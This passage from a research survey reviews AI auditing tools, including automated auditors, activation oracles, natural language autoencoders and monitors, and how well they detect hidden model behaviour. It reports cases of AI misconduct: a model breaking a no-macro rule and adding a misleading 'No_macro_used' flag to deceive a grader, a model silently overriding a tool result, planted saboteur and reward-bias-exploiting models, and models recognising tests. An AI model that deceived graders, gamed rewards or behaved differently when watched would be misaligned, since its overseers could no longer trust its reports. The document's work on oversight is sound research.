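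The subject model may also recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a check that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and made the scenarios more realistic. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Some models then missed the opportunities to misbehave, because these now came later and among more mundane material.

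Newer versions borrow more from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs Petri's tests inside actual programming tools, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds each test by continuing a real programming session. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It says it has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people outside the company can trust the results.

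General-purpose auditors can find some serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and open sabotage is easier to provoke than behaviour with a rare trigger.

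### Trained and prompted searchers on equal budgets

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to break its developer's rules. In one example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a list of steps. A category is more useful than a single prompt because many real users may send something that fits it.

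One method trained a model by reinforcement learning to write better categories. The other had a strong general-purpose model look at the most successful questions so far and describe what they had in common, then tested related questions and repeated the process. For the same number of questions to the subject model, both found worse violations than random sampling. The second method tended to improve faster, especially when few questions were allowed.

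This counts against the idea that a searcher needs its own reinforcement learning, but the prompted method was not purely general-purpose, because it also used models trained to generate realistic categories and questions, and a trained reward model to score the replies. The budget counted only questions to the subject model and excluded training and the use of the strong general-purpose model.

*BLOOM-WILT* matched computing budgets more strictly, though none of its searchers had special training. On one small model, Bloom's ordinary method with repeated attempts reached an average score of 51% for encouraging self-harm. The score rose to 66% when the auditor could revise its strategy after seeing earlier scores, and to 100% when the method also steered the subject model's word choices towards replies that were already fairly probable. Across four models and eight behaviours, the combined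 method beat the ordinary one in 30 of 32 cases. All four models had only three or four billion weights, but the gains show that a plain prompted auditor is a weak baseline for a trained helper.

None of these experiments compares a current general-purpose agent with a helper trained using the propensity bound when both have the same total budget. A full comparison would have to count training, questions to the subject model, the judge's work and the hours people spend reviewing results.

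The answer would also depend on how widely a trained helper can be reused. Suppose training one takes as much compute as a million test questions, and it finds a behaviour in 100 questions where a prompted agent needs 1,000. It would save 900 questions per behaviour, so it would make up for its training after about 1,100 behaviours. WeirdChat has over 1,300 patterns, but only about 220 for each model. With these made-up numbers, a helper would be worth training if it worked on all six models, but not if it had to be retrained for each one.

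## How models are trained to explain activations

The searchers in those experiments worked mostly with the text that goes into and comes out of a subject model. An activation explainer works with the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token between input and output. Training an explainer takes many activations paired with correct descriptions or answers, which nobody can write just by looking at the numbers. The designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

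### Why an ordinary assistant cannot read activations

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers. By the middle layers, the list holds information about the token, the sentence and its topic, and what might come next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers at every stage.

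If an overseer pasted a model's activations into a chatbot, the chatbot would process them as digits and decimal points, and nothing in its training connects those numbers with meanings. Each model also learns its own way of encoding meanings during training, so the numbers that go with "Paris" in one model may go with something unrelated in another.

Someone who has the subject model's weights can run a copy of it on a prompt such as "The meaning of X is" and replace the embedding of X with the activation. The activation has the right length, and the copy uses the same code. But the copy's first layer has only processed embeddings, and activations from the middle layers follow different patterns. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) describe such methods as often brittle. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also treats this mismatch as the problem that training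 solves.

To build an explainer, researchers need a program that copies activations out of the subject model, a place to insert them in the explainer, and training that teaches the explainer what they mean. If the explainer is not a copy of the subject model, it also needs a learned mapping from the subject model's activations to its own.

### Describing neurons

The earliest approach turns activations into text before the explainer sees them. A neuron produces one number per token, so a program can run the subject model on a large collection of text and pick out the passages where that number is highest. The explainer, another language model, then reads these passages and describes what they have in common, such as "names of cities". OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to do this for GPT-2's neurons.

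To score a description, a second language model, called a simulator, reads new text and predicts from the description alone how strongly the neuron will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a neuron's real activations for the words "We left Paris in May" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. A simulator given the description "cities" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.88. A simulator given "capitalised words" might predict 10, 0, 10, 0 and 10, for a score of 0.61. The description "places and months" could score close to 1.

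Most of the descriptions in OpenAI's experiment scored poorly. More capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) then fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to write descriptions, and used it to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They report that its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

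Steinhardt cites this small model's lead over GPT-4 as evidence for specialised helpers. The comparison shows that training on the right data can make up for size, but not that reading activations requires a specialist, because this kind of describer works from passages of text, which an ordinary assistant can also read. As general models improve, a small model's low cost may be the more lasting advantage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a full set of descriptions for a large model could number hundreds of millions or even billions.

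The score is also only a proxy for a good description. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on an existing set of descriptions. Their best explainer scored slightly higher than those descriptions, 45.6 against 43.3 on a scale where perfect correlation is 100. They attribute this to errors in the original descriptions. Another possible explanation is that training favours wording that is easy for a simulator to use.

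### Answering questions about hidden instructions

*LatentQA* (December 2024) trains a model to take activations as input and answer any question about them. To get correct answers for training, Pan and colleagues put the information in the subject model's prompt themselves. For example, they might tell the model to imagine it was a pirate, ask it what colour the sky is, and save its activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as how the assistant would speak ("Like a pirate"). The explainer, a copy of the subject model, received the activations and a question, and learned to predict the answer's tokens. The dataset had 16,732 examples of goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

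An explainer that always received activations from the instruction itself could learn to copy the instruction's words. For part of the training, the researchers therefore gave it only activations from the text after the instruction. These activations still carry traces of the instruction, because a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In one test, a hidden instruction told the subject model to pretend to be one of 25 famous people and fictional characters or, in a harder version, one of 25 scientists. None of them appeared in the explainer's training data. Using only activations from the user's messages, the explainer identified the persona with 100% accuracy on the easier version and 92% on the harder one. GPT-4, which read the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, scored 2.7 and 18.7 points lower. For example, it could not tell Claude Shannon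 from Alan Turing when the replies hinted only at codebreaking. A copy of the subject model without the explainer's training scored more than 75 points below the explainer on both versions. This is strong evidence that the training works, but an overseer who already has the instruction would learn nothing new from the explainer.

Pan and colleagues also adjusted the subject model's weights until its activations led the explainer to describe it as a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist. The adjusted model gave harmful replies to every harmful request in the test and to 87% of the harmless ones, whereas the original model gave no harmful replies. The explainer's answers must therefore depend on something that also affects the model's behaviour.

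### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training would prepare an explainer for tasks it had not been trained on. They kept the questions about hidden instructions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In another added task, the explainer receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training used about a million examples and, for an eight-billion-weight model, took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

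The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation to the numbers already at its placeholder, rescaled so that both have the same length:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here h is the placeholder's own list of numbers, v is the activation and the bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) then shrinks to (0, 5), which is added to h, and the oracle continues with the sum, (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations from different layers without adjustment.

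The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them gave hints about a word but never said it. In training, the oracle had received activations only from the original model, but it still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations. When a model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations and had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

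Oracles can also explain differences between the activations of two models. Karvonen and colleagues ran an original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the result to an oracle. Its answers helped an auditing agent identify what the copy had learned, such as to give risky financial advice. This worked about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

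More varied training data generally helped. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and test had their best result with all three kinds of data. The oracles' greatest weakness is that they answer even when they have little information, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the oracles' problems to faults in the original training data.

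### Passing activations through a list of concepts

An oracle gives no reasons for its answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes answers easier to check by passing the information through a short list of concepts. Its encoder has 32,768 directions in activation space, each of which can stand for a concept. For each token, the encoder measures how strongly the activation expresses every concept, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, an adapted copy of the subject model, receives only those concepts and the question. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

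The encoder and decoder first train together on 48-token passages of web text. The subject model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder learns to predict the last 16 tokens. In a second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse. When the harmful request was presented as part of a dream, the decoder recognised it in 50% of cases, while the other methods, including asking the subject model directly, did so in less than 30%. With a more complicated jailbreak, removing the limit on the number of concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the short list can leave out important information.

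The list of concepts is most useful when the decoder's answer is surprising. Llama 3.1 8B usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but in about half of cases the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts. This is weak support for the decoder's answer, because the same description also mentioned full stops, and a concept that broad may be active on many prompts.

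A second example is more convincing. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder suggested about 30% of the time that the model was thinking of times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All these question-answering designs require the overseer to think of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original,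 the description must have carried most of its information.

The verbaliser is a full copy of the subject model, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer the activation came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description, not the original text. A final learned step therefore converts it into an estimate of the original activation.

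Verbalisers that started as plain copies of the subject model wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and wrote a summary of what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

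Reinforcement learning then improves both models. For an activation h and a description z, the verbaliser's reward is the negative squared error:

reward = −|h − reconstruction(z)|²

For the openly released versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. At the same time, supervised training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the real activation. A KL penalty helps keep the descriptions readable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later replication on Qwen3-8B in which this process ran for 500 rounds, with eight descriptions per activation.

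The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Supervised training reached a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How a false description can score well

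Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is higher for text about Korean history, and the second is higher for formal writing. The subject model reads a formal passage about Korean history that quotes no letters, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8). The verbaliser generates three candidate descriptions of this activation.

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
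| Formal text about Korean history | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.01 + 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Formal text about Korean history, quoting a king's letter | (0.6, 0.7) | 0 + 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Formal text about cooking | (0, 0.7) | 0.36 + 0.01 | −0.37 |

The second description has the highest reward even though the letter doesn't exist. The reconstructor has learned that royal letters tend to appear in texts that are very much about history, so mentioning one moves the first number closer to its target. If mentioning a general's letter had the same effect, it would earn the same reward. The reward measures how closely the activations match, not whether the description is true of the passage. Getting the topic wrong therefore lowers the reward substantially, but an invented detail that fits the topic may not lower it at all.

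Real autoencoders make the same kind of mistake. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to check many such claims and found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims were false. Further training barely reduced the rate of false claims. The best practical sign that a claim was more likely to be true was that it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

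The two models could also develop a private code, in which words no longer have their ordinary meaning. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers looked for a subtler code in the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

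In another test, the researchers changed the subject model's behaviour by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. Only about half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", and some of the lines were odd. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, later used the method on differences between models and recovered most of the secret words from the hinting game.

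### Audits before release

Anthropic used autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as part of testing whether a new model will behave safely in the real world.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. An overseer using an activation oracle would probably not have known what question to ask to discover this.

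In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's, and a separate method that traces causes inside the model supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

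The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model, contains a more worrying example. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although nothing in its output did.

The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary programming sessions showed suspicion, and both were about designing evaluations.

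The percentages depend on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count. Sampling random tokens can also miss a suspicion that appears only briefly. When the model was tested on whether it would resort to blackmail, it stated its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

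They also had an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate a model with a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented research that the reward models used in training share biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it exploited them. Agents with an autoencoder could discover this motive without searching the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. But the autoencoder didn't help them find significantly more of the model's odd habits. An agent that could search the pretraining data found the invented research almost immediately and gained nothing from the autoencoder.

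The method takes a lot of compute, which limits how widely auditors can use it. Reinforcement learning for a subject model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. The method also generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long agent transcript to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

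### Models that explain themselves

An explainer built from a copy of its subject model may have an advantage because it already represents information in the same way. Li and colleagues tested this by training several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. Each training example paired a feature, which is a direction that another method had extracted from Llama's activations, with a description of it. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations, which were not in the training data.

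| Explainer | New features, rated by a judge model (0–100) | Whole activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

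The explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the one it explains, since the earlier version of Llama did equally well. Success seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are. On whole activations, even the untrained copy beat every trained explainer that represented information differently, though it had five attempts. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B improved greatly when the researchers trained the conversion between the models' activations in advance, so its low score without that step was partly due to a poor connection between the models.

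Sharing a code also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments on a subject model. In one experiment, the subject model completed "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen and 5% for Qwen's predictions about itself without this training. In another experiment, the explainer had to predict how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The corresponding figures were 83%, 58% and 9%. Without the training, Qwen seldom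 predicted any change, although the answer changed in about half of the cases.

In these experiments, a trained copy explains the original model, which stays fixed. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, by contrast, the observer is part of the subject model. After the training described earlier, it is trained with reinforcement learning on harder questions, such as how likely the assistant is to show some behaviour if a particular part of the prompt changes. Its penalty is the squared difference between its estimate and the rate in the assistant's sampled replies, so an estimate of 70% when the sampled rate is 90% gives a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04. In other questions, it has to pick the property that describes the assistant's next reply over alternatives based on other models' replies.

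This practice nearly tripled the length of the observer's reasoning and raised its average AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823. Unexpectedly, asking the assistant about its own conduct also worked better after the observer's training, with average AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers do not know why. The assistant may have acquired some of the observer's skill, or its misconduct may have become easier to detect.

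It is also unclear whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states. Its training rewarded correct predictions about visible replies, so it could have succeeded by learning the assistant's habits instead. Researchers could test this by altering the assistant's activations and checking whether the observer reports the change.

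## Whether activation explainers tell more than the transcript

An overseer can read a transcript or have a strong general-purpose model read it, so an activation explainer is worth using only if it adds something to that reading. The fair test compares how well the same overseer does on the same transcript with and without the explainer. The difference is the explainer's uplift, which can be zero even if all the explainer's answers are correct.

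Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an explainer can learn to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, without reporting anything further about the model. This is called text inversion. Suppose the subject model reads a film review, and the explainer correctly answers that the review is positive. The explainer may have detected the subject model's own assessment, or it may have recovered the words "a wonderful film" and inferred the answer from them. In either case, an overseer who already has the review gains nothing. Tests that only count correct answers therefore overrate explainers, and so do tests that compare an explainer with an overseer who hasn't seen the text.

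### Models with something to hide

Text inversion can't reveal a secret that appears nowhere in the text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They described the models' activations using autoencoders trained only on the original models, before this fine-tuning. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of tokens.

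The clearest evidence comes from places where three models with different secret words processed identical text. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

Most of the evidence for uplift comes from models like these, which researchers have fine-tuned to hide something. Such narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are easy to spot. If descriptions of a conversation about cooking keep mentioning the moon, an auditor has a lead. Behaviour that arises without such training usually has a cause in the prompt, which anyone with the transcript can see.

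### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explainers on behaviour of this second kind. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a subject model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses after each edit and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

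In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference, so the input names had caused the mistake.

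The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims with changes in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had picked each of those edits as worth trying.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could also make as many as five calls to examine the subject model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few labelled features. One call to either kind of autoencoder could cover 32 tokens. The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because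 that would have amounted to running the experiment.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

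No tool helped any of the predictors, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini significantly worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the subject, with more or fewer calls, and with all 4,433 claims, including the vague or unreliable ones they had filtered out. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

### Why the tools did not help

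The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With a tool, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but the corrections and the new errors roughly cancelled out.

In one of the bad changes, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user had never mentioned that channel, and Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. From the transcript alone, the predictor leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would change the behaviour, because the name appeared nowhere else. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to listing famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor switched to the wrong answer.

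Karvonen and colleagues found a more general problem in the autoencoder's output. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the transcript already showed both. The predictor needed the link between them, and only 3 of 479 true claims came with a description stating that one caused the other. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001.

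The autoencoder's descriptions also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, probably because they rarely pointed to a cause. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

### How far the result reaches

Anyone who can try an edit doesn't need a tool to predict its effect. Anthropic uses explainers in its system cards for questions that are much harder to check, such as whether a model knew that its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of knowledge might be easier to find in activations than the cause of a coding mistake. The activations may also contain the link between cause and behaviour, and better tools might find it.

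They are still cautious about the system cards, because claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction. For example, a model's belief that its way around a permission check was legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have gone around the check otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most system-card examples lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

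Explainers might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody would have thought of. An autoencoder seemed to do this for Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to English prompts, but two older Claude models often guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues gave them descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the original autoencoder paper, which the models could not have seen in training. They asked for five guesses at the cause, ten times per behaviour. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1's first guess was correct nine times out of ten.

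Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Someone also still has to find out which of the guesses is right. But the result makes it less likely that the autoencoder was needed to come up with these explanations. An explainer may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for odd behaviour nobody has noticed yet, but CHIVE did not test this use.

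### Training models to predict their own changes

CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model was given one of its own conversations followed by a claim, and answered yes or no. On behaviour from new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus.

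The training also carried over to a task it hadn't included. The researchers took forum posts whose writers wonder whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's opinion. They asked each model whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The trained model did worse on exam questions that came with a hint. When the hint had made no difference, it wrongly answered yes 53% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus.

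Specialised data therefore brought a model with eight billion weights close to the level of a far stronger general-purpose one. But the trained models did not seem to be introspecting, since Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, Qwen predicted its own behaviour better than Llama could predict it. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage in predicting oneself may be fragile, or it may take more data to appear when the behaviours are so varied.

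Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. When other models used them to predict the effect of edits, weak predictors improved, but strong predictors did worse than with the transcript alone.

### Does a monitor need the original activations?

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler tool, the activation monitor. It reads a model's internal computations and gives a probability that the model has behaved in a certain way, rather than a description in words. In the main experiment, four open-weight models judged forum posts after a hint from the user, and the monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. The monitor was a small addition to the model it monitored and switched on only after the conversation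 ended.

One monitor worked from the original conversation. Others worked from the subject model's computations on an altered version: a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the same conversation with an added system prompt. Those computations were not the ones that had produced the answer.

Monitors that worked from the original conversation had an average AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the subject model. The average was 0.95 to 0.97 for monitors that used the single-message version and 0.87 to 0.91 for those that used a paraphrase. Across the experiments, using the original computations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. Someone with the transcript and the subject model's weights could therefore get nearly all the benefit by running the text through the model again.

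The original computations helped more when paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint mattered. In these cases the behaviour depended on the exact wording, so a monitor working from a summary or rough copy would be least reliable. A simple baseline that measured only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative also did well overall, but much worse on these cases.

Every monitor in the experiment used the subject model's activations, so the results do not show how an activation monitor compares with a separate general-purpose model that reads the text. The experiment also covered only questions with two possible answers.

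### When the reader is stronger than the subject

An explainer can help a weak reader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, from November 2026, tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen answered once from the text and once from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random points in the text. The researchers phrased the questions in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of them.

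A plausible reason is that guessing a writer's age or first language helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining teaches it to infer these traits. Training as an assistant probably doesn't teach it to report them. The descriptions revealed information that the model had but did not express well when asked.

Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with access to Opus would have little reason to examine Qwen's activations to answer these questions. In CHIVE, too, the reader, Opus, is far more capable than the subject, Gemma 3 27B. Neither study tests a subject as capable as the best available reader, which is what a developer would face when auditing its newest model. Such a subject might pick up on things that no reader could get from the text. The researchers suggest that tests for stronger models should use attributes that those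 models can't report reliably, but they ran their own tests only on Qwen3-8B.

Another of their tests was closer to CHIVE. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen chose the wrong answer, a judge model read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced the choice. Results improved early in the autoencoder's training, then levelled off, and no change to the autoencoder raised them much. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain the CHIVE result.

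### Why longer training made some scores worse

All the scores rose during the first 100 of the autoencoder's 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Two then fell, even though the reconstruction of the activations kept improving. The descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem that Qwen had answered without writing out its working.

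The training reward depends only on how well the activation can be rebuilt from the description. The method a model used may matter to an auditor, but describing it may help less in rebuilding the activation than copying a phrase from the text. Text inversion, in which the explainer reproduces the text, is therefore a good way to earn the reward. One experimental version, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, copied runs of about 11 tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance in the activations. The figure was about 80% with this version's descriptions.

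The researchers improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a combined record of earlier tokens. They also had Opus reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one description changed from mentioning "Korean language club" events to mentioning an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". They therefore limited this reward to 50 rounds at the end of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness. Together, the changes improved most test scores.

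They also tried to cover long transcripts with less computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on what the auditor is looking for. A secret word showed up mainly where the assistant's turn began, so averaging diluted it. Signs that Qwen was making something up were spread across the whole invented passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

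Auditors can also save money by describing only some of the tokens. Torrielli and colleagues looked for descriptions that mentioned an attack or a concealed fact. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was about 96% as likely to produce at least one such description as describing all of them. They chose the tokens by their place in the conversation, such as in the user's message or the assistant's reply, which usually worked better than choosing them by measurements of the model's computations.

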